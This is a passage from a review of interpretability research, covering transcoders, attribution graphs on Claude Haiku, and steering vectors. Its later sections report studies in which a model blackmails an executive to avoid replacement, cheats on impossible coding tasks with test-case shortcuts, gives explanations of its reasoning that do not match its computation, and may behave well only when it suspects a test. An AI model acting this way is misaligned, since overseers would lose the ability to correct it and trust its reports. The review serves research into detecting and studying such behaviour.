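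Their main test was grammatical agreement. After "The teacher" the model should prefer "is", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". Let m be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". To measure one latent's effect, researchers can swap its strength on "The teacher" for its strength on "The teachers", as Cunningham and colleagues did with names, and see how much m changes. Repeating this for every latent would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effect as

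(rate at which m rises with the latent's strength) × (strength on "teachers" − strength on "teacher")

If m rises by 0.2 per unit and the latent's strength goes from 1 to 4, the estimated effect is 0.6. This is the same first-order approximation that explains steering. One backward pass gives the rates for all latents. For better accuracy, the team used the rates at ten points between the two strengths. They estimated the effects of latents on one another in a similar way, and kept only the nodes and links with large effects.

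Each circuit was tested by holding everything outside it at its average value. Fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons preserved only half. This comparison overstates the latents' advantage, because an error node counts as one node but can carry a whole vector of unexplained information. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

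The team also used the circuits to make a classifier rely less on gender. They trained it to recognise professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, then had a person remove the latents that seemed irrelevant to profession. This raised accuracy on balanced data from 62 to 88 percent, although neither the training nor the removal used examples that separated gender from profession.

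### Transcoders: imitating a layer

Links measured this way hold only for the inputs used to measure them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent on one sentence. That result doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether Polish ones always do. It is hard to generalize because the signal passes through an MLP between the two latents, and the responses of the MLP's thousands of neurons depend on the rest of the input.

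A transcoder replaces the MLP with a wider, sparser one. It has an encoder and a decoder like those of a sparse autoencoder, but a different target. If x is the MLP's input, T(x) the transcoder's output and z₁, z₂, … the strengths of its latents, training minimises

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

so T(x) has to match the MLP's output instead of rebuilding x. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct contribution of latent i in one layer to latent j in a later one is

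zᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the direction that latent i writes and eⱼ is the encoder row of latent j. Suppose dᵢ = (0.6, 0.8) and eⱼ = (1, 0.5). Their dot product is 1.0, so latent i contributes 2 when its strength is 2, and 3 when its strength is 3. Only the strength depends on the prompt. The dot product is a fixed property of the weights, which researchers can read without running any text.

In a blind rating, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder latents. Transcoders also preserved the predictions of models with up to 1.4 billion weights at least as well as sparse autoencoders did, although the team had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

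The researchers then tried to work out what some latents in GPT-2 meant without reading any text that activated them. One latent received input from latents for semicolons at the current token and from latents for years, surnames and an opening bracket at earlier tokens. They guessed that it fired on semicolons between academic citations, and the hidden examples confirmed this. This method guards well against confirmation bias, since the researchers couldn't fit the circuit to a label they already had in mind.

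### Building an attribution graph

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If aₖ is the list of latent strengths at layer k, the imitation of the MLP at layer ℓ is

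ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

The largest version for Haiku had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active per token.

Writing to many layers shortens the explanation. On a prompt about capital cities, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with latents in the first layer. The shorter circuit is easier to read, but it may hide steps that the original model performs.

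Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives what the team calls a replacement model. Its errors accumulate from layer to layer, so for each prompt they build a more exact local version. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's approximation of it, and add these differences back as fixed error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token position draws from earlier ones, and the factors that rescale activations. The local model's output matches the original's exactly, but only because of these corrections.

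With these parts frozen, the input to each latent is a simple sum, and researchers can draw the computation as an attribution graph. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The link from node s to node t has the value

A(s→t) = a_s w(s→t)

where a_s is the strength of s and w adds up all the direct routes between them, including routes through the frozen attention. The values of the links into a latent add up to its input before the threshold. Error nodes have links going out but none coming in, so nobody can trace what caused them.

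Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the links and rescale those entering each node to sum to 1. If N is the resulting table of links, the total influence along paths of every length is

N + N² + N³ + …

For example, if one latent supplies half of the input to a second, and the second supplies 0.4 of the input to the answer, that path contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Pruning the nodes with little influence on the answer typically leaves a tenth of the graph's nodes and loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour. A person then labels the remaining latents and groups those that play similar roles.

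The finished graph describes the local replacement model, so it is still a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, researchers suppress or activate groups of latents in the original model and compare the effects with those the graph predicts. In one set of tests, the estimated influence of one latent on another predicted the effect of ablating the first fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. One layer after an edit, the original model and the local replacement had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew quickly over further layers, so long chains of influence in the graph are less certain than short ones.

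### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to several case studies. In the simplest, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised this answer, or it might first identify the state and then its capital.

In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. Separately, latents for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the model name some capital. These two paths meet in a group that promotes "Austin". The graph also contains direct links from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas.

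Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but hardly changed the "say a capital" group, and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin. Suppressing the "capital" latents weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely intact. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model produce words that weren't capitals. These results fit two paths, one through Texas and one through "say a capital", that join late, at "say Austin".

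The most direct test replaced the intermediate step. The team ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching circuit through California to Sacramento. They then suppressed the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain this, so the intermediate step evidently affects the answer. Similar swaps with places that aren't US states sometimes needed much stronger edits, perhaps because those latents fit the circuit less naturally.

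### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In the rhyming study, researchers asked Haiku for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to write most of the line and look for a rhyme only at the end, but the study found otherwise.

Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They received input from latents for the sound of "grab it". The "rabbit" latents also contributed to the word "like", helping set up a comparison with a rabbit. Suppressing the "rabbit" latents made the model write a line ending in "habit". Editing the same latents at other tokens had no effect on the final word.

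In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues activated latents for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended the new line with the chosen word 70 percent of the time, often with a different sentence leading up to it. This is good evidence that the model can choose a target word early and write towards it. But they found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have lacked a latent for the planned word.

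*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) independently confirmed the effect in small models. Steering with cross-layer transcoder latents revealed it, but six standard steering methods did not. This extends the result to other models, though the evidence still depends on the same kind of tool.

### How Claude adds, and how it explains its addition

The graph for Haiku on "36+59=" contains parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, using latents for numbers near 36 and near 60 to reach a total of around 92. Another computes the last digit, using a latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" that activates latents for totals ending in 5. The rough total and the last digit together give 95.

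The middle step of the last-digit path resembles an entry in an addition table. The model needs this step to combine information about the two numbers, because a single latent that adds a separate input from each number can't act as a detector for a total of 5, for example. Suppose a latent fires when p(x) + q(y) is positive, where x and y are the two numbers, and that it fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) are both positive, and so is their sum. The same four terms make up the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those pairs must also have a positive sum. The latent would therefore also fire for a total of 4 or 6.

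When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a first number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98. The answer stayed roughly the same size, but its last digit changed to that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the latents for a second number ending in 9 gave 91. The same logic would predict 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the simple account misses some details.

The model also reuses the addition-table latent in text that contains no explicit sum. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960, the latent helps the model predict the year 1995. Replacing it with the latent for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

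When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for its answer contained the same parallel paths as before, with no sign of the method it described. The explanation resembles what people write about addition, and the model probably learned it from such text. The method it used to add developed separately, because that method helped it predict the right number.

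In another case, Haiku's written reasoning didn't show where its answer came from. The researchers asked for five times the cosine of a large number and suggested that the result was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The graph showed that it got this value by dividing the suggested 4 by 5, and when the researchers changed the suggested answer, the supposed calculation changed to match. They had chosen the problem expecting something like this, so the example doesn't show how well the method would find false explanations that nobody suspects.

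### How much the graphs cover

The case studies are successes that the researchers selected. Their estimates of how often the method works are much more modest.

| What they measured | Result | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement model predicts the same token as the original | 50% of prompts | An 18-layer research model |
| Graph gives satisfying insight | About a quarter of prompts tried | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
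| Human time to understand a circuit | A few hours | Prompts of only tens of words |

The 50 percent figure comes from the largest transcoder for a small model, not from Haiku. It covers only prompts on which the model was right but less than 80 percent confident, which excludes the easiest predictions. It also applies to the full replacement model, without the corrections that make the local version match the original model. Lindsey and colleagues' figure of a quarter is a rough judgement, and even their successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The estimate of hours comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). In *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, an outside user of the method reports that annotating activations by hand for a first experiment took several days.

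### What a graph leaves out

Freezing the attention patterns removes part of the explanation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. An attribution graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the answer, but not why the model attended to it. The problem is worse for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention fixed during their interventions, so those checks could not reveal the missing step.

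Attention from one token to another depends on pairs of latents, one at each token. If 100 latents are active at each token, there are 10,000 possible pairs. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to explain attention patterns through these interactions and add them to the graphs.

Error nodes can block an explanation completely. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused. But nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request. The transcoder had probably been trained on little text like it. Failing on unusual inputs is a serious weakness for safety work, where those inputs matter most.

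A graph normally includes only active latents, but an inactive one can be essential to explaining an answer. When someone asks Haiku a question, its "can't answer" latents are active by default, and latents for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers have to notice that the "can't answer" latents are inactive. They found these latents by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin. When they suppressed the "can't answer" latents, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

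Each graph also explains only one output on one prompt. It can show how the model adds 36 and 59 without showing how it adds numbers in general. The weights between transcoder latents are the same for every prompt, but many of the largest weights connect latents that are never active together. Feature splitting makes it even harder to combine graphs from different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and found no latent that was active on all of them.

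### When an edit works through an unused route

Swapping Texas for California is convincing because the answer changes as predicted. But an edit can also produce the predicted answer through a pathway the model was not using, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes as an interpretability illusion.

Suppose an activation is (1, 0) for cities in Texas and (−1, 0) for cities in California. No later layer uses the first entry, but a nonzero second entry would cause later layers to change the answer. The model gets its answer from somewhere else.

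Researchers now edit the Texas activation along the direction v = (0.71, 0.71) so that its dot product with v matches that of the California activation. The dot products are 0.71 for Texas and −0.71 for California, so they subtract 1.42v, or about (1, 1), which gives (0, −1). The answer changes because the second entry is no longer 0. Giving either entry alone its California value would not have changed the answer, because the first entry doesn't affect it and the second is 0 on both prompts. The direction v seems to carry the model's knowledge of the state, but the edit only works because v links the difference in the first entry to the second entry, which the model doesn't use on these prompts.

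The Dallas study has some protection against this. The Texas latents were active on the original prompt and weakened when the researchers suppressed the Dallas latents, and the direct suppression tests agreed with the rest of the graph. But activating the California latents could still have worked partly through an unusual route. The researchers also held earlier layers at values that matched the graph's direct effects, which made some of the agreement automatic. They therefore relied most on changes in the model's output, where the illusion can arise.

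Ablation can produce the opposite mistake. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that removing a latent the model uses may leave the answer unchanged if the model has a backup route. Makelov and colleagues require further evidence that the model uses the edited direction, though they do not reject editing as a method.

### Open tools and replications

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public library for making attribution graphs, with an interactive viewer on the interpretability site Neuronpedia. The library, *circuit-tracer*, also lets users set latents to chosen values and see how the output changes. In a joint review later that year, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from several organisations counted over 7,000 graphs made on Neuronpedia.

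By then, several groups had rebuilt the method for open models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with up to 4 billion weights. They reproduced many of the original findings, and their graphs generally made sense, though some parts were missing or unreadable. Cross-layer transcoders usually did better than separate ones for each layer, but not dramatically better, and they need much more memory. The models were small and often showed simpler behaviours than Haiku.

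*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes an interface meant to reduce the human effort by having an AI model write an explanation from a picture of the circuit and a summary of the important latents. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) addresses longer texts by building graphs from whole turns of a conversation instead of single tokens. In one test, eight questions each called for a different paragraph of a 12-paragraph instruction, and the relevant paragraph's share of the influence was always higher than with a neutral question. The paragraphs were deliberately distinct, so this is an easier task than tracing an argument spread over a long document.

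The joint review also raised a more basic problem. Other researchers had found that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like rotation, but attribution graphs for the same task show addition-table latents. Both descriptions may predict the right answers, but the review suggests that transcoders may "shatter" a smooth shape into separate pieces. Transcoders are trained to produce accurate outputs from a few active latents, not to preserve shapes.

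### Counting characters on a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined a case where they could compare both descriptions closely. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines break in text with a fixed line width. To do this, it has to keep track of the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. It cannot simply count tokens, because they vary in length.

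The team first tried probes and interventions without a graph, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They then used an attribution graph and found latents for the position in the line, the line width and the number of characters remaining. Ten latents covered the position, counted in characters, with two or three active at a time. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65.

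The researchers then averaged the activations at each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation among these averages, which lay along a twisting curve. The curve is a compromise between giving each count its own perpendicular direction, which would take 150 dimensions, and putting all the counts on a single straight line, which would make nearby counts hard to tell apart. The ten latents correspond to points along the curve, and mixtures of neighbouring latents approximate the positions in between.

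Removing the six dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens. In a more precise test, the team replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count. Making this edit in only the six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line.

Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a particular offset. In a simplified version, both curves are circles and each character adds 2 degrees. A count of 42 is then at 84 degrees and a width of 50 at 100 degrees. A head that rotates the count by 16 degrees makes the two line up, so their dot product is highest when 8 characters remain. If 20 remain, they are 24 degrees apart and the dot product is still 0.91, so one head gives only a rough estimate, while several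 heads with different offsets give a much better one.

The model then has to compare the number of characters left on the line with the length of the next word. It represents the two quantities in nearly perpendicular sets of dimensions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. In one of the team's examples, the line has 8 characters left. The word "tin" would fit, but "aluminum" needs 9 characters including the space before it, so the model starts a new line.

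Describing all this through separate latents would require a long list of links between particular counts and particular widths. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". They don't regard the latents as wrong, since they used them to find the curve and the latents reconstruct it well. But the geometric description explains the comparison more simply, because one rotation covers many pairs of numbers. This approach was practical here because the researchers knew which quantity to measure along the curve. For a concept such as deception, nobody knows what the corresponding scale would be.

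*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) started with a model writing sentences of a requested length and found a countdown circuit that the model also uses in many other tasks. It relies on the same geometric representations of length and position as Haiku's circuit. This is some evidence that researchers can study one prompt or task in detail and then find where else the model uses the same computation.

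*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested whether training a model to arrange its character counts along an idealised helix would improve its line breaking. The average error was 7.3 characters after this training, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. Over counts from 20 to 300, the helix explained 34 percent of the variation in the model trained towards it, but only 19 percent in the more accurate, ordinarily trained model. A simple curve can therefore be a useful description of a model's counts even if a different arrangement works better for the task.

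## 2025–2026: what steering vectors do reliably and where they fail

Researchers kept using steering vectors to study broad traits such as sycophancy because the vectors can affect whole conversations, although they don't reveal the steps of a computation as attribution graphs do. In 2024, Tan and colleagues showed that many vectors shift the model's behaviour in the wrong direction on some inputs. Over the next two years, other groups measured large effects on safety-relevant behaviour and proposed explanations for these failures.

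### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and co-authors introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. The method starts from a description of the trait in ordinary language. Researchers instruct the model to show the trait in one set of answers and to avoid it in another. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets.

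Researchers can watch for drift in a trait during a conversation or during training by taking the dot product of the model's activations with such a vector. They can also use this measurement to screen training data. If the answers in a dataset score higher for sycophancy than the model's own answers to the same questions, training on them should make the model more sycophantic. According to *VSPO* (2026), researchers have used persona vectors to monitor such shifts and to counter them during or after training. Anthropic's *assistant axis* describes a related direction in several open models that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual role as a helpful, professional assistant.

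Most of this work covered only a few traits. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) made vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. An AI judge rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. They called a trait "natural" if it averaged at least 70 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. The table shows the number of natural traits in each group and the average gain in points at the highest steering strength.

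| Traits | Natural, Qwen | Gain, Qwen | Natural, gpt-oss | Gain, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 general, such as sarcasm | 3 | 21 | 7 | 11 |
| 17 for a clinician, such as empathy | 6 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 for a schoolteacher, such as patience | 6 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 9 for an agent, such as resourcefulness | 9 | 4 | 9 | 2 |

Steering changed the models most on traits they don't normally show, with the largest gains for exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy. The scale partly explains this pattern, because a trait that already scores 95 can gain at most 5 points. The small gains for agents therefore don't show that those vectors are weak. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, was one of the two models under test, although its results were similar to GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits in a third model.

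The default traits mostly matched what one psychologist wanted. Without having seen the results, the psychologist marked seven of the 17 clinician traits as desirable, and six of those were natural in both models. The seventh, a preference for exploring a patient's thoughts, was desirable only in moderation.

The method failed completely for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the evil answers needed to make the vector. Zeng and colleagues instead took a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model, and it worked on the original. A failed extraction is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a trait. The steered model still sometimes refused, and the refusals appeared in its written reasoning.

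In a test of all 171 pairs of general traits in Qwen, adding both vectors at once sometimes weakened both traits, but only when neither was natural.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Some of the largest effects on unsafe behaviour come from vectors for emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get each emotion's vector, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations on neutral text vary most, because these could reflect things unrelated to emotion.

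In one test, the model chose between pairs of 64 activities, such as formatting tables or helping to defraud elderly people. The researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, then steered the model at the tokens describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a rise of 212 points turns an even choice into a 77 percent preference. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well each vector's activation had predicted the model's preferences without steering.

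Two other tests concerned misbehaviour. In the first, the model acts as a company's email assistant. It learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the second, it has to write a function that sums a list faster than is realistically possible. It can admit this or cheat with a shortcut that works only on the test cases. The table shows how often the model misbehaved when the researchers added or subtracted a vector 5 percent as long as a typical activation.

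| Behaviour | Vector | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail | Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Cheating | Desperate | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Cheating | Calm | 100% | 30% | 0% |

On seven impossible coding tasks, the model cheated about 5 percent of the time with the "desperate" vector strongly subtracted and about 70 percent with it strongly added. Subtracting the "calm" vector made the model write in capitals and interrupt itself. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating without visible emotion in the text, so someone reading the transcript would not have noticed the cause.

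A vector could improve one behaviour while worsening another, and its effect could reverse at higher strengths. Adding a little anger increased blackmail, but adding more reduced it, because the enraged model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Adding either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail. Adding calm prevented both blackmail and cheating but made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting it made the model harsher.

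Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions", meaning that an internal representation of an emotion makes the model behave like a person who has it. They stress that this does not imply the model feels anything.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions whether the directions represent emotions or only vocabulary. The researchers had told Sonnet not to name the emotion in its stories, but a story about desperation still contains words that often occur near "desperate", such as those about arrest and losing a job. In the paper's tests, averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore context, also identified emotions in text, including on new topics. Removing every text that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the score by only about one point.

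This undermines the argument from decoding, but the critics didn't test steering. Sofroniew and colleagues also changed only the dose in a message about taking a painkiller, from safe to dangerous, and the emotion readings changed with it. That result is harder to explain by vocabulary, because the wording stayed nearly identical.

### When a model suspects a test

The blackmail experiment used an early version of Sonnet 4.5. The final version often recognised the scenario as a test and never blackmailed anyone. The zero rate could mean that the model would also behave well in a real company, or that it behaved well because it suspected a test.

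Steering can help auditors check, before release, whether a model's good behaviour depends on detecting that it is being tested. Auditors collect activations on prompts that look like tests and on realistic ones, compute a vector from the difference, and subtract it while the model goes through the evaluation. If misbehaviour becomes more common, detecting the test may have been suppressing it. But the edit may also have damaged the model's judgement in general, so auditors need to repeat the evaluation with random vectors that disturb the model equally. Unchanged behaviour is reassuring only if the subtraction removed the model's representation of being tested. The model may have other ways to represent this, and it may stop mentioning a test while still treating the situation as one.

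### Inputs that steer the wrong way

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. For about a third of all inputs, adding the vector made the intended answer less likely relative to the alternative. The share of these "anti-steered" inputs ranged from 3 percent in the most reliable set to 50 percent in the least reliable.

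They tried to reduce this by making vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or a ready-made answer. All seven produced vectors that worked on average, and none was clearly the best. Vectors made from the same questions but different kinds of prompt often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. How well steering worked depended much more on the behaviour being steered than on the kind of prompt.

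Adding more examples of the same kind would not have helped much either. Vectors made from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, but with 200 or more, repeated samples gave almost identical vectors, and the main experiments used 250. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun's thesis, concludes that one fixed direction is too simple to capture some behaviours. It uses the same model and 36 datasets, so it isn't an independent replication.

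Results also vary between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. One method, DoLa, compares the predictions of different layers. The other two, function vectors and task vectors, reuse activations from worked examples to make the model perform a task. The study suggests that results from a few models may not hold for others, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary steering vectors fail, because it didn't test the difference-of-means method that Braun and colleagues studied.

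### Poor separation or sharp curvature

One explanation for the failures is that the two sets of activations used to make the vector overlap too much. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured this with the ratio

‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² ÷ (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative ones)

In the earlier example, the cheerful prompts averaged (2, 1) and the gloomy ones (0, 1), so the top of the fraction is 4. If each group has a total variance of 1, the ratio is 2 and the groups are fairly distinct. If each has a total variance of 8, the ratio is 0.25 and they overlap heavily.

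Bhattarai and Alhanai found that this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how well steering worked across six models and 38 datasets. The correlation barely changed when they accounted for differences between datasets or layers. To find out why, they made artificial activations with a known true direction. The ratio tended to be higher the closer the difference of means was to that direction (rank correlation 0.91), and it depended only weakly on how many other features were active. Poor separation may therefore mean that the vector is poorly aligned with the intended direction. They emphasise that these are correlations, and they tested only multiple-choice answers.

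*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different cause. The first-order formula treats the effect of steering as linear, but the true effect curves, much more sharply in some directions than in others. In a sharply curved direction, a small change to the vector can cause a large change in the output, and that change differs between inputs because it depends on how the later layers respond.

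Suppose the curvature is 1 along one axis and 100 along the other. The vector (5, 1) lies almost entirely along the flatter axis, but its average curvature, weighted by the square of each entry, is (25 × 1 + 1 × 100) ÷ 26 ≈ 4.8. Removing the second entry to get (5, 0) turns the vector by only 11 degrees and shortens it by 2 percent, but reduces its curvature to 1.

Azizi and colleagues made the same kind of correction in real models. They estimated the 15 most sharply curved directions at a layer and removed the steering vector's component along them. The corrected vectors had a cosine similarity of more than 0.974 with the originals. Across 36 combinations of model, task and layer, the curvature of the sharpest remaining direction was lower than that of the sharpest original direction by a median factor of four. This factor describes the worst case, so the curvature along a particular vector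 may change by a different amount.

When the models wrote full answers, the corrected vector outperformed the original in all 25 comparisons. The differences were largest for a vector meant to make models refuse harmful requests. The table shows refusal rates, with ranges over the layers tested.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Corrected vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
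| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

The original vector made both models less safe. Reversing its sign was not enough to fix this. In the four refusal conditions where the original had the wrong effect, the corrected vector outperformed the reversed one by 23 to 38 percentage points.

Azizi and colleagues also report that the removed component, used alone, reversed the intended behaviour in every condition, on 53 to 100 percent of inputs. They counted a reversal whenever the unwanted token was more probable than the wanted one after steering. Unlike Braun and colleagues, they did not compare this with the unsteered model. Random vectors also had reversal rates of 60 to 86 percent in most conditions, so the improvement in full answers is better evidence for the correction.

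Poor separation alone can't easily explain that improvement. Removing a few percent of the vector slightly lowers the numerator of the separation ratio but doesn't change the spread of the activations, so the ratio predicts no gain. The sharply curved directions are also different from those along which activations vary most, and the two sets overlapped about as little as random ones would.

Curvature alone doesn't explain the differences between behaviours either. Azizi and colleagues attribute the curvature mostly to the model's later layers, which are the same for every behaviour. But Braun and colleagues found that anti-steering rates in a single layer of Llama 2 ranged from 3 to 50 percent, depending on the behaviour. One behaviour's vector could contain more of the sharp directions than another's, but neither study measured both properties on the same datasets.

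The two causes may well coexist. Poor separation would make the vector point the wrong way, and curvature would make even a good vector unpredictable at higher strengths. Azizi and colleagues made each vector from only 20 pairs of examples, within the range where Braun and colleagues found that vectors varied widely, so some of what the correction removed may have been noise that a larger sample would have averaged out. Applying the correction to vectors made from several hundred pairs, for behaviours with good and poor separation, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

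### Misalignment as a side effect

A vector that reliably produces one behaviour can also change others. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this with a vector derived from one narrow task, writing insecure code. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on that task, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding prompts, and averaged the difference between their activations. They then added this vector to the original model and gave it harmful requests unrelated to code.

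The original model gave no coherent harmful answers on two safety benchmarks. With the vector, it gave them to 23 percent of requests on one and 35 percent on the other, compared with 20 and 29 percent for the fine-tuned model. The steered model's answers also contained less irrelevant code. The same thing happened in five other models, to different degrees.

In a separate test of steering strength on Qwen3.5-27B, harmful answers rose from 0.3 percent at a strength of 1 to 37 percent at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5. Only 4 of the 313 answers at that highest strength were still coherent, so the zero doesn't show that the model was safe again. A safety test at a single high strength could easily miss the rise in harmful answers.

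Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not cause a comparable increase, so the effect depends on what the vector contains. People steering for ordinary purposes would not normally start from a model trained to write insecure code. A 2026 study by Xiong and co-authors, cited by Cao and colleagues, is more relevant to them. It found that vectors meant to make models follow an output format or refuse fewer harmless requests also made jailbreaks more successful.

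The term "emergent misalignment" also slightly overstates what Cao and colleagues measured. Their benchmarks consist of openly harmful requests, which models with the original form of emergent misalignment often still refuse, so the results mainly show that steering weakened refusal.

### Credit for the wrong trait

A steering vector may improve the intended score by changing something else that the score also reflects. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) audited a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic and more truthful by comparing it with random vectors. The strengths were adjusted so that every vector changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

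The real vector raised the score by 4.23, more than any of 320 random vectors did. But the random vectors still raised it by 1.12 on average, about a quarter as much, while their average effect should be zero under the first-order formula. This suggests that simply disturbing this model tends to make it look less sycophantic on this test.

Outperforming random vectors also doesn't show that a steering vector's exact direction matters. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular to the steering vector. Vectors that point mostly elsewhere but have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to it produced 73 percent of its effect. Many different directions would therefore outperform random vectors in the usual comparison.

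Luo and colleagues checked what the vector had changed by writing two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. A more truthful model should correct the first user and agree with the second. They tested Qwen and a DeepSeek model, scoring each with two methods. Steering raised the score when the user was wrong in all four cases, but in three it also lowered the score when the user was right. This suggests that the vector made the model disagree with users in general, which a test with only mistaken users would not have shown.

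The results differed when people rated free-form answers. For DeepSeek, steering raised the share of correct answers to mistaken users by 17 percentage points without harming answers to users who were right. For Qwen, the increase was less than 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. How researchers interpret a vector can therefore depend on how they score the answers as well as on the model.

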